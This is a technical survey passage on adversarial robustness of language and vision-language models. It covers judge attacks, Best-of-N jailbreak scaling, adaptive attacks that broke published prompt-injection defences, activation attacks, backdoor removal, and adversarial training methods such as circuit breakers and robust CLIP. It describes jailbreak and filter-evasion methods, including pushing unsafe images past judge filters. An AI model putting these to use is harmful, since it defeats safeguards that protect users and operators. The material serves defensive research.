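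The standard that human raters apply also varies between studies. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, raters looked for intent to comply and ignored whether the instructions would work, so a faulty recipe could count as harmful. StrongREJECT is meant to measure whether the answer gives useful information. Even raters given the same instructions do not always agree, so some of a judge's apparent errors may be the raters' mistakes.

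### Attacks on judges

An attacker can also target the judge, since it is a model that reads untrusted input. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) found that adversarial text could raise the scores that language-model judges gave, and that the judges' resistance depended heavily on their instructions and underlying model. No defence tested in the paper was best on robustness, ordinary accuracy and cost together.

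Judges that look at images are vulnerable too. Companies use them to rate generated pictures and to block unsafe ones. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who can change an image's pixels within a fixed limit but not the judge's instructions. It distinguishes judges that report the probability of answering "Yes" to one question, judges that combine answers to many small questions, and judges that write out a rating. Adapted versions of existing image attacks raised the scores given by all three kinds, though often only by a limited amount, because an attack that suits one scoring procedure may not suit another.

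Their own attack exploits the procedures' shared tendency to base high scores on the model confirming that certain things are in the picture. It alters the image to make the model more likely to answer "Yes" to simple questions, and to move the model's internal vectors towards those of unaltered pictures that received high scores. These changes transferred between kinds of judge better than those made by earlier attacks. Someone could use them to get an unsafe picture past a filter or to improve an image generator's place on a leaderboard.

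A judge can also give misleading results without anyone attacking it. Suppose a model writes 100 harmful answers and an output filter blocks 80, so the true attack success rate is 20%. An independent judge that recognises 80% of harmful answers would find 16 of the remaining 20. But if the evaluator uses the filter's own model as the judge, it will find none, because it has already classified all 20 as safe, and the defence will appear perfect whatever its quality. A judge with similar training to the filter would find somewhere between 0 and 16, and the shared errors in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that using a model from another company is not enough to remove the problem. Human checks of a sample of the answers that passed the filter would reveal the problem.

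### Success over many attempts

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an attacker who fails can simply try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1%, the chance that 1,000 independent attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

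*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) tested an attack that sends a model the same request up to 10,000 times, with new random changes to the spelling and capitalisation each time. The attack needs no gradients and does not use failed attempts to guide later ones. On 159 HarmBench requests, it succeeded on 89% with GPT-4o, 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 52% with a version of Llama 3 defended by circuit breakers. A single unaltered request worked on Sonnet only 0.6% of the time. With 100 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on half of the requests with GPT-4o, at a cost of about $9 for the whole set.

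Repeating a prompt with random changes worked better than repeating it unchanged. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 altered attempts succeeded on 24% of requests, about 3.5 times the rate without changes. When Hughes and colleagues sent a prompt that had worked once again, it led to a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. A published jailbreak may therefore fail when someone else tries it, even if the model has not changed.

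Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will flag at least one of 1,000 harmless answers about 63% of the time, so a model that never complied could appear to fail on most requests. Hughes and colleagues avoided this by reading every flagged answer themselves, though they counted partial information as a success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest judged success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after a correction for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers for each request. If 22% of flagged answers are actually harmful, a single one is weak evidence of a successful attack, but the chance that at least one of ten is harmful would be about 92% if the errors were independent.

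### Why real curves flatten

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least one attempt succeeded for 41% of requests when each was tried 100 times, and for 78% when each was tried 10,000 times. If every request were equally hard, the 41% figure would imply a success probability of about 0.53% per attempt, and just 1,000 attempts would succeed at least once for 99.5% of requests.

The formula is not at fault. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that it fitted each request separately. But requests differ in difficulty, and the published rate is an average over all of them:

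success after n attempts = average over requests i of [ 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ ]

Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of succeeding for half the requests and a 1 in 100,000 chance for the other half. After 100 attempts per request, the expected share of requests that have succeeded at least once is 32%. After 1,000 it is 50%, because nearly all the easy requests have succeeded and hardly any of the hard ones have. After 10,000 it is still only 55%. A real set of requests has many levels of difficulty, so the curve bends gradually.

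Success rates for prompt injection also flatten with more attempts, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every case had been equally hard, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

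Hughes and colleagues found that a power law described their curves well:

−log(success rate) ≈ a · N^(−b)

Here N is the number of attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. When fitted to only the first 1,000 attempts, the law predicted the success rate of text attacks after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that such a law requires a particular distribution of very hard requests, in which the density of the per-attempt success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Llama 3 8B did not follow the law. Its success rate rose faster because every request succeeded within the permitted attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the rise.

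Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a cheaper way to estimate risk. They assume that the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its parameter α from n attempts per request. The predicted success rate after N attempts is then

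1 − (1 − success rate after n) · (n / N)^α.

An α of about 0.21 would fit Sonnet's measured success rates of 41% and 78%, so each tenfold increase in attempts would cut the share of requests that have not yet succeeded by about 39%. Across their own tests, Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than an attack called ADV-LLM with one attempt, but better with 15.

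Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the power law holds at much larger budgets, arguing that b slowly increases with the number of attempts, so attacks succeed on the remaining requests faster than a fixed power law predicts. In Biroli's model, the barriers that different requests present follow a bell curve, and extremely hard requests are rarer than a beta distribution implies. The model, fitted to at most 100 attempts, predicted success rates up to 10,000 attempts. If Biroli is right, an evaluator who relies on a fixed power law would underestimate a very persistent attacker's success rate, and Hughes and colleagues did underestimate the final rate on the models that were easiest to break. However, Biroli's evidence comes from five open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and mostly from adding noise to the input vectors instead of changing the text.

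Biroli also distinguishes between trying more versions of a request and sampling more answers to each version. With N versions and M answers to each, the attack fails only if all N × M answers are harmless. Biroli found that sampling several answers per version can achieve the same success with less computation than sampling one, which earlier work had concluded was best.

### Adaptive tests and the lesson from classifiers

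More attempts help an attacker only if the attack can work. A defence that blocks one fixed attack may fail against a slightly different one, so researchers need adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence, to test whether it is sound.

Researchers working on image classifiers were slow to learn how to test defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to break a specific defence. In 2017, hardly any published defences came with an adaptive test. By 2020 nearly all did, yet Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques to break or seriously weaken all thirteen defences they selected from leading machine-learning conferences. The original evaluators had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how their own defence differed.

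Several defences only made attacks harder to compute. For example, one defence kept just the largest few outputs of each layer and set the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the image made the network's internal state jump and its gradients became useless. An attacker can respond to such a defence with a search method that needs no gradients. If one processing step has no gradient, the attacker can run it normally but substitute a similar, smooth function when computing gradients. If a defence makes random changes r to the image, the attacker can average over them:

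gradient of the expected output ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ f(x, rᵢ)

The average points towards changes that work for most random choices. When attacking defences that detect suspicious images, Tramèr and colleagues often made an image's internal features match those of an ordinary picture from another class. M-Attack matches the features of a target picture in much the same way.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (Tramèr et al., 2020) used attacks that were usually simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. Tramèr et al. started with plain gradient descent, worked out why it failed, and changed only what was necessary. They concluded that this process can't be fully automated, because each defence fails for its own reasons. A standard set of attacks such as AutoAttack can expose a weak defence but cannot replace someone trying to break a new one.

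### Twelve language-model defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* applied this lesson to language models. Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and eleven others, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released it in 2025, and it appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They tested twelve defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. All their attacks repeat the same cycle of proposing inputs, scoring the results, keeping the best and using them to propose more. They used four families:

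- Gradient attacks used GCG, against one defence only, because the team considered these methods unreliable for text.
- Reinforcement learning trained an attacking model, which had five rounds to improve each attack and 32 separate sessions for each case.
- In the search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, using feedback from the target and a score from another model. It could query the target up to 800 times.
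- More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes, where they could watch the agent's actions and revise their text.

The table shows results, in percent, for seven defences against prompt injection on a subset of AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a standard template from the benchmark. The first two defences change the prompt, the next four filter the input or output, and MELON runs the agent a second time and compares the tool calls from the two runs.

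| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 81 | 39 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 49 | 39 |
| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 56 | 59 |
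| MELON | 0 | 89 | 71 | 58 |

The search attack succeeded in 75% of cases against undefended GPT-5 Mini, whereas the fixed attack never worked on that model, with or without a defence. Someone who tested only the fixed attack would have reported perfect security. PIGuard resisted attacks best with Gemini, but the agent then failed nearly half the tasks that it could otherwise complete. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of cases when the attacker did not know about the defence and 95% when the attacker did.

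The other five defences did no better. RPO adds optimised text to the prompt, and attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded against it in 98% of cases, while attacks using gradients succeeded in 96%. Circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign rely on training. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded every time against the first two, and search attacks raised the success rate against Meta-SecAlign from 2% to 96%. Data Sentinel checks whether an input makes a model forget a secret. Attackers could still replace the user's classification task with their own, which the model performed with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

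Human participants beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that were also used to test the search attack, which succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours people, because many tried each scenario while the search ran once. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%, and two others did worse than the search. Most submissions failed. Against the MELON defence, at most 2.4% succeeded with any model, so a defence can stop nearly every attempt and still be broken when many people try.

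The automated attackers also exploited flaws in the scoring. In one run against StruQ, the attacking model could choose the text that the target should produce, and it learned to repeat a phrase many times. Language models tend to continue such repetition, so the score rose even though the attack did not test the defence. The team checked all successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

These results do not show which defences are stronger, because the team mostly tested each one on the benchmark from its original paper. The 98% for harmful requests and the 90% for hijacked agents therefore measure different things. The AgentDojo tests used 80 cases and left out the banking tasks. The team also excluded CaMeL and similar systems, because fixing the plan in advance guarantees that the attack fails in most of those cases. As a result, the twelve failures provide little evidence about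 defences that restrict what an agent can do.

The attackers also had generous resources. They knew the defences, and the search attack received the filters' confidence scores, which a company could hide. The team chose not to measure how much effort a defence adds to an attack, because security should not depend on an attacker giving up after a few days of computing. That is the right standard for deciding whether a defence is sound, but a company facing mostly casual attackers may also want to know the added effort. Results from the search attack suggest that it was often small. With Gemini, successful searches took a median of 14 to 46 queries against the defended agents, compared with 13 without a defence.

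### Changing activations or weights

Even a skilled tester will miss some attacks, because nobody can try every prompt. A model may resist every known jailbreak but fail on one invented next year. Some researchers therefore give testers powers that ordinary users lack, hoping to find harmful behaviour that an unforeseen prompt could also bring out.

One way is to change the model's activations, the vectors that pass between its layers. Let h(x) be the activations that input x produces at some layer, and g the part of the network after it. The tester looks for a change δ such that

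g( h(x) + δ ) ∈ U, where the size of δ is at most ε.

Testers can also attack a model's weights by fine-tuning it on a few examples. Gradient methods work well here, as they do for embedding attacks, so a failed attack is less likely to be due to a weak search. If fine-tuning quickly restores a harmful ability, the safety training had probably hidden the ability without removing it.

The argument for such tests is that every prompt affects later layers through the activations. Many different prompts might produce similar internal states, and a tester can look for those states without knowing the prompts. If harmful behaviour is hard to produce even with direct control of the activations, it should be harder still to produce with text.

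Changing a model's activations is an ordinary security test if its weights are public, because anyone can make the same changes. For closed models, whose users can only send inputs, the objection is that a tester might push the activations into a state that no text or image can produce. The developer might then make the model less useful to prevent a failure that could never occur. Supporters can reply that someone might steal the weights, but that is a different threat from an unforeseen prompt.

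The bridge comparison is also imperfect, because a bridge that holds a heavy load will hold a lighter one too. A small region around one set of activations may not include the states that a very different prompt would produce. Passing the test would therefore rule out failures on unforeseen prompts only if the permitted changes covered every state that a real input can produce, and nobody knows how to specify those states.

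These tests are therefore useful for closed models only if they predict failures under new kinds of prompt. Researchers could check this by testing several models with altered activations or weights, and then attacking them with methods that the developers had not seen. Biroli's experiments offer slight evidence that the tests might predict such failures, because the same mathematical model described repeated attacks with noise in the input vectors and with changes to the characters. But the two kinds of attack could still expose different weaknesses.

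## Training models to resist attack

Developers can also train a model on attacks against its prompts, embeddings or activations. For an image classifier, the attack and the training both use the loss on the correct label. Open-ended outputs usually have no correct label, so developers have to decide which attacks to generate, which answer to reward and how to keep the model useful.

### Rewarding a refusal

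For harmful requests, researchers usually pick one safe answer and one harmful answer in advance. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used the same safe answer every time: "Sorry, I can't do that." Let x be a harmful request, y the safe answer and ŷ the harmful one. The attack first looks for the permitted version x′ that makes ŷ most probable. Training then adjusts the weights θ to

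minimise over θ: −log P(y | x′) + log P(ŷ | x′) − log P(v | u)

The first term rewards the model for refusing despite the attack, and the second penalises it for giving the harmful answer. In the third term, u is an ordinary request and v is a good answer to it. Without this term, the model may learn to refuse everything.

Because the attack aims at one particular text, the model may learn to avoid ŷ without learning to avoid other harmful answers.

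The second term also has no lower limit. Cutting the probability of the harmful answer from one in a million to one in a trillion lowers the loss by 13.8, while raising the probability of the refusal from 50% to 100% lowers it by only 0.7. Xhonneux and colleagues found that when this term dominated, the model stopped answering ordinary requests. They therefore removed nearly all of the incentive to lower the term beyond a cut-off.

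### Training on adversarial prompts

The most direct approach is to train on prompts that an attack has found. *HarmBench* (2024) introduced one such method, R2D2, alongside its collection of harmful requests. Running GCG from scratch at every training step would take too long, so R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts and improves eight of them at each step with five iterations of GCG. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the model trained with R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B. The improvement was smaller against attacks that do not resemble GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, and *HarmBench* suggests that developers may need to train on several different attacks.

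R2D2 also made the model refuse harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as HarmBench's harmful ones, and the model answered only 42.5% of them. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied with "Could you please tell me a story?". It sometimes complied with harmful requests too when they were worded politely, so it had partly learned to refuse requests based on their writing style.

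Standard tests can miss an adversarially trained model's tendency to refuse harmless questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the adversarially trained model R2D2 scored 61.7%, while Zephyr, a comparable chatbot without adversarial training, scored 60.3%. But evaluators usually present MMLU questions without the special markers that surround a user's message in a chat. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the markers, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 questions.

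### Training on perturbed embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the slow search for text by attacking the embeddings. If E(vᵢ) is the vector for token i of the request, the attack replaces it with

E(vᵢ) + δᵢ, where the length of δᵢ is at most ε.

For Mistral 7B, ε is 5% of the average length of a token's vector. Each attack takes ten gradient steps, which require a total of 20 forward and backward passes through the model, compared with about 2,570 for each attack in R2D2.

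Their first method, CAT, uses the three-part loss above. The second, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations and compares the trained model with the original one. Let P₀ be the original model's probabilities, and let

h = log[ P(y | x′) / P(ŷ | x′) ] − log[ P₀(y | x) / P₀(ŷ | x) ].

The number h measures how much more strongly the trained model favours the safe answer under attack than the original model did without an attack. Training minimises (h − 1/(2β))². For Google's small Gemma model, β is 0.25, so the loss is lowest when h is 2, where the odds of the safe answer have risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The loss increases again above that point, so training does not push the model to refuse ever more strongly.

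The first two columns of numbers give the percentage of attacks that succeeded on 40 harmful requests. The third gives the percentage of harmless requests the model answered, and the last gives its score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 75 | 87.5 | 100 | 7.28 |
| Zephyr 7B, R2D2 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 | 5.74 |
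| Zephyr 7B, embedding attacks | 5 | 10 | 99 | 5.51 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.5 | 90 | 100 | 6.74 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 17.5 | 77.5 | 100 | 5.81 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 25 | 40 | 97.5 | 8.14 |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAT | 5 | 40 | 65 | 7.39 |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAPO | 0 | 0 | 90 | 7.53 |

Training on altered vectors, which no user could type, made the models more resistant to text attacks. The altered vectors were responsible for this, because the same fine-tuning without them hardly changed GCG's success rate. But PAIR still succeeded on most harmful requests with Mistral. CAT also made Phi-3 refuse about a third of the harmless requests, and all the trained models became worse at conversation.

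Theorists have begun to explain why robustness carries over from vectors to text. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies a simplified model with a linear embedding, in which the attacker corrupts the last few examples in a prompt. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related result, that training on suffixes of length *n* can protect against suffixes of length *n*². Neither result covers attacks such as PAIR, which rewrite the whole request.

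CAPO needs much less compute than R2D2, but the exact difference is uncertain. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 needs 299 times as many passes through the model. Their estimate assumes 2,000 training steps for R2D2, but *HarmBench* describes 500, which would reduce the ratio to about 75.

### Training on altered activations

A perturbation can also enter deeper in the network. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, start from the view that fine-tuning mostly suppresses harmful abilities without removing them. An attack on the activations may reach those abilities more directly than a prompt can. Let h(x) be the activations at some layer and g the rest of the network. For each request, the attacker and the developer solve

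attacker: minimise over δ: loss( g(h(x) + δ), ŷ )
developer: minimise over θ: loss( g(h(x) + δ), y )

where the length of δ has a fixed limit. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, and only at the positions of the request, so that the attack could not write the answer itself. On Llama 3 8B they combined this method with embedding attacks. They also penalised changes in the model's answers to ordinary requests. The table compares the result with plain refusal training, in percent.

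| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Refusal training | With embedding and activation attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR success | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Success when the attacker writes the answer's opening | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG success | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| MMLU score | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

The training took about nine times as many passes as refusal training. On Llama 2, the same combination matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure with over 700 times fewer passes, though only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. The true attack success rates may be lower than those in the table, because Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that in some cases most of the answers their judge flagged were false alarms. They still found working jailbreaks by hand.

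Their experiments with backdoors help show whether activation attacks protect against prompts that nobody has foreseen. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted during training, that makes a model misbehave. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot include it in the training prompts. Earlier work had also found that ordinary adversarial training could strengthen a backdoor. Perturbing the activations made it easier to remove backdoors without knowing their triggers. This is some evidence that the method can remove behaviour that a search over prompts would miss, although the researchers had a rough description of the bad behaviour to train against.

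### Circuit breakers

The methods above all generate attacks during training. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) train models without generating attacks. They reason that many different prompts can lead to a harmful answer, but the model has to pass through similar internal states to write it. If training disrupts those states, the developer does not need to predict the prompt.

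Let h₀(x) be the original model's activations for text x, and h(x) those of the model in training. The method uses one loss for harmful text and one for ordinary text:

harmful text: max( 0, cos( h₀(x), h(x) ) )
ordinary text: | h₀(x) − h(x) |

At the start the two models are identical, so the cosine is 1. Training rotates the activations for harmful text until they are at right angles to the original ones, where the first loss reaches zero. The second loss keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. At step t of T, the weights on the two losses are proportional to 1 − t/2T and t/2T, so training begins with only the first loss and ends with both weighted equally.

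A model that already refuses harmful requests will not enter the harmful states when given one. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from many of the harmful examples, leaving only the answers. They included refusals among the ordinary examples so that the model would keep its ability to refuse.

The table shows attack success rates in percent on HarmBench requests, with MT-Bench scores in the last row.

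| Attack | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B, R2D2 | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Attacker writes the answer's opening | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| MT-Bench score | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

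R2D2 was slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, which it had trained on, and against a multilingual attack (4.7% compared with 7.3%), but much worse against the other attacks in the table. Circuit breakers also reduced conversation quality only slightly, although refusals of ordinary requests from real users rose from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral and from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama 3. Protection depended on the training examples too. Models trained on only one category of harm resisted requests in that category best, and training on narrow categories such as cybercrime generalized less well to other categories than training on broad ones.

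Some of this benefit may not require training the model itself. Zou and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the same examples to detect harm from the unmodified model's activations and stop the answer. Averaged over plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack, the success rate on Mistral was 14.3% with the classifier and 11.2% with circuit breakers. However, the attacks were not aimed at the classifier, which made its task easier.

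The robustness figures reported for circuit breakers were too optimistic. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few simple changes to the embedding attack, which then succeeded every time. Later text attacks also broke the defence.

Circuit breakers also worked on a vision-language model, cutting its compliance with harmful requests under a PGD image attack by 84%. But they apply only to content that a model should never produce. As Zou and colleagues acknowledge, they do not defend against an attack that makes a model misidentify an object, because the wrong label is not harmful in itself.

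### Making the vision encoder robust

To defend image descriptions against attack, a developer needs a standard for correct output. An earlier method, TeCoA, adversarially trained CLIP's image encoder to match each ImageNet picture with the name of its class. This turns the problem back into classification, but the encoder adapts to 1,000 fixed names and represents other things worse. The loss also depends only on the image vector's direction, so doubling the vector's length would change the input to a language model without changing the loss.

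Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, avoid labels altogether. Their method, FARE, takes the original encoder's output for the clean picture as the correct answer:

L(x) = max over z within ε of x: ‖ φ(z) − φ₀(x) ‖²

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, φ is the encoder being trained and z is the attacked picture. PGD finds the z whose features are furthest from the original ones, and training moves them closer. The clean picture is one of the permitted values of z, so its features must also stay close to the original ones. A developer can therefore put the new encoder into an existing vision-language model without retraining anything else.

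Training took two passes over ImageNet and about 0.2% of the compute used to train the original CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues then tested the encoders in LLaVA with untargeted attacks. The table gives CIDEr scores for captions of COCO photographs and the percentage of correct answers on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures. Both robust encoders were trained with a budget of 4/255.

| Encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 |
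|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

FARE kept more of the performance on clean pictures, but attacks still cut its score by more than half on both tasks. The clean score for reading text in pictures dropped the most, from 37.1% to 27.6%. The encoder also learns any mistakes the original encoder makes, since training treats the original's features as correct.

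In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a second loss to this one. The new loss pulls the attacked picture's features towards its own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption. They report better robustness than FARE on classification, captioning and question answering. Full captions give the encoder more information to preserve than class names do, but the training pictures must have captions.

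### Adversarial training from the start

FARE's attachment to the original features limits how far it can change them. A developer with more compute can instead train the encoder on attacked images from the beginning. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, did this with CLIP's own loss on about a billion pictures from the web. For picture x with caption y, the loss is

−log [ exp( cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(y)) / τ ) / Σₖ exp( cos(φ(x + δ), ψ(yₖ)) / τ ) ]

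where ψ is the text encoder, the sum covers all captions in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar captions. The attacker chooses δ to make the picture match the wrong captions. At 4/255, the new encoder classified 60.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly without having trained on ImageNet's labels, compared with 35.4% for FARE and 0% for the original CLIP. On clean pictures it scored 74.8%, close to the original's 76.6%. It was a larger network with more training data than FARE, so the new approach does not account for the whole difference. Adversarial training also often multiplies the cost of training CLIP by five to ten.

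*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compares encoders of this kind in LLaVA and also tests training the whole model end to end. In this second step, PGD alters the picture to make the correct answer to an instruction less probable, and training adjusts the language model and the connecting network to give that answer anyway. The table shows averages over two captioning tests and four question-answering tests. The attack had a budget of 8/255 and combined several runs of APGD with different target answers.

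| Encoder and training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| Original CLIP, end-to-end adversarial training | 54.8 | 0.0 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Encoder adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6 | 10.1 |
| Encoder adversarially pretrained on web images and captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
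| The same, with end-to-end adversarial training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

Pretraining on attacked images with captions made by far the largest difference. The encoder in the last two rows is the same size as the original CLIP, so the gain did not come from a larger network. Malik and colleagues conclude that training on images and text together is the critical factor, and that scale alone is not enough. Their comparison does not fully separate the effect of text from that of scale, because the encoders trained only on ImageNet also saw far fewer images. A test with a billion images and no captions would separate the two effects.

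End-to-end training helped only when the encoder was already robust. With the original CLIP, it damaged clean performance and gave no protection, and Wang and colleagues had also found that it made the model collapse. Malik and colleagues suggest that fragile visual features leave the language model with nothing reliable to adapt to. Even with a robust encoder, the best results came from leaving the encoder unchanged. Updating it during end-to-end training lowered the caption score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

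The robust models also produced less toxic text under image jailbreaks, although nobody had trained them for this. But the best model lost more than half its caption score under perturbations of 8/255, and recent transfer attacks on commercial models have used perturbations twice as large.

### Training on a wider range of attacks

R2D2 and the image methods protect best against attacks like those in training. Some newer methods therefore mix or vary the attacks. MixAT adds some text attacks to embedding attacks and, according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, takes about as long as CAT or CAPO. OpenAI goes further by training its attacking model, GPT-Red, alongside the models that are learning to resist it.

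*Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to images. An image-editing model is trained to alter images so that a vision-language model answers questions about them wrongly, for instance by adding a distracting object. The editing model receives a reward of 1 if the vision-language model answers wrongly twice in a row, 0.2 if the edit is valid but does not work, and 0 if the edit changes the objects in the question too much. The last rule keeps the original answer correct. The vision-language model then trains on edited images for which it answers correctly three to seven times out of ten, since it would learn less from easier or harder ones. The editing model's first training examples only added objects, but it also learned to remove and replace objects and to make invisible pixel changes.

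After three rounds, accuracy on a test of spatial perception rose from 71.0% to 80.3%. Training on unedited pictures alone reached 74.8%, so the attacks contributed more than half of the gain. On a test with high-resolution pictures, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 72.4%, but training on unedited pictures alone reached 71.8%. Both tests are ordinary benchmarks, so they don't measure how well the model resists an attacker who targets it. Bao and colleagues say the method would be difficult to extend to open-ended tasks, because success there is subjective and the editor would have no clear reward.

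Few robustly trained models have faced adaptive attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues tested Phi-3 with the random search attack of Andriushchenko and colleagues, which succeeded on every request against the original model and on none after training with either CAT or CAPO. However, they used the attack's published settings, and much of its strength comes from a handwritten prompt that an attacker could rewrite for the new models. *The Attacker Moves Second* did adapt its attacks, and broke all the training-based defences it tested. Malik and colleagues used gradients through the entire model, which is a demanding test for small pixel changes but does not cover other image edits.

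### Model size and the balance of compute

Larger models might be easier to defend, or developers might be able to protect models by using more compute than attackers. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested both possibilities in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They mostly turned the models into classifiers, such as spam filters, so that they could count successful attacks without a judge to grade the outputs.

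Increasing model size alone did not reliably improve robustness. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that the benefit of size depends on the type of attack.

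Howe and colleagues found that adversarial training made models of every size they tested more robust. They added 200 newly attacked examples to the training pool in each round, and on several tasks five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they needed more compute overall because each example took more compute to process.

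Larger models also resisted some unfamiliar attacks better. All the models had trained on adversarial text at the end of a prompt. When the attacker placed the text slightly earlier, large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably protected against adversarial text at the beginning of the prompt.

To compare attackers with defenders, Howe and colleagues measured how much compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic scales, the relation was roughly a straight line:

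attack compute ∝ (training compute)^s, with s below 1 for every model size

If s were 0.5, for example, a developer who used four times as much compute for training would force the attacker to use only twice as much. For a model of fixed size, the attacker therefore gains more than the developer from each doubling of compute. s describes only how the two amounts of compute grow relative to each other, not whether an attack takes more or less compute in total than training.

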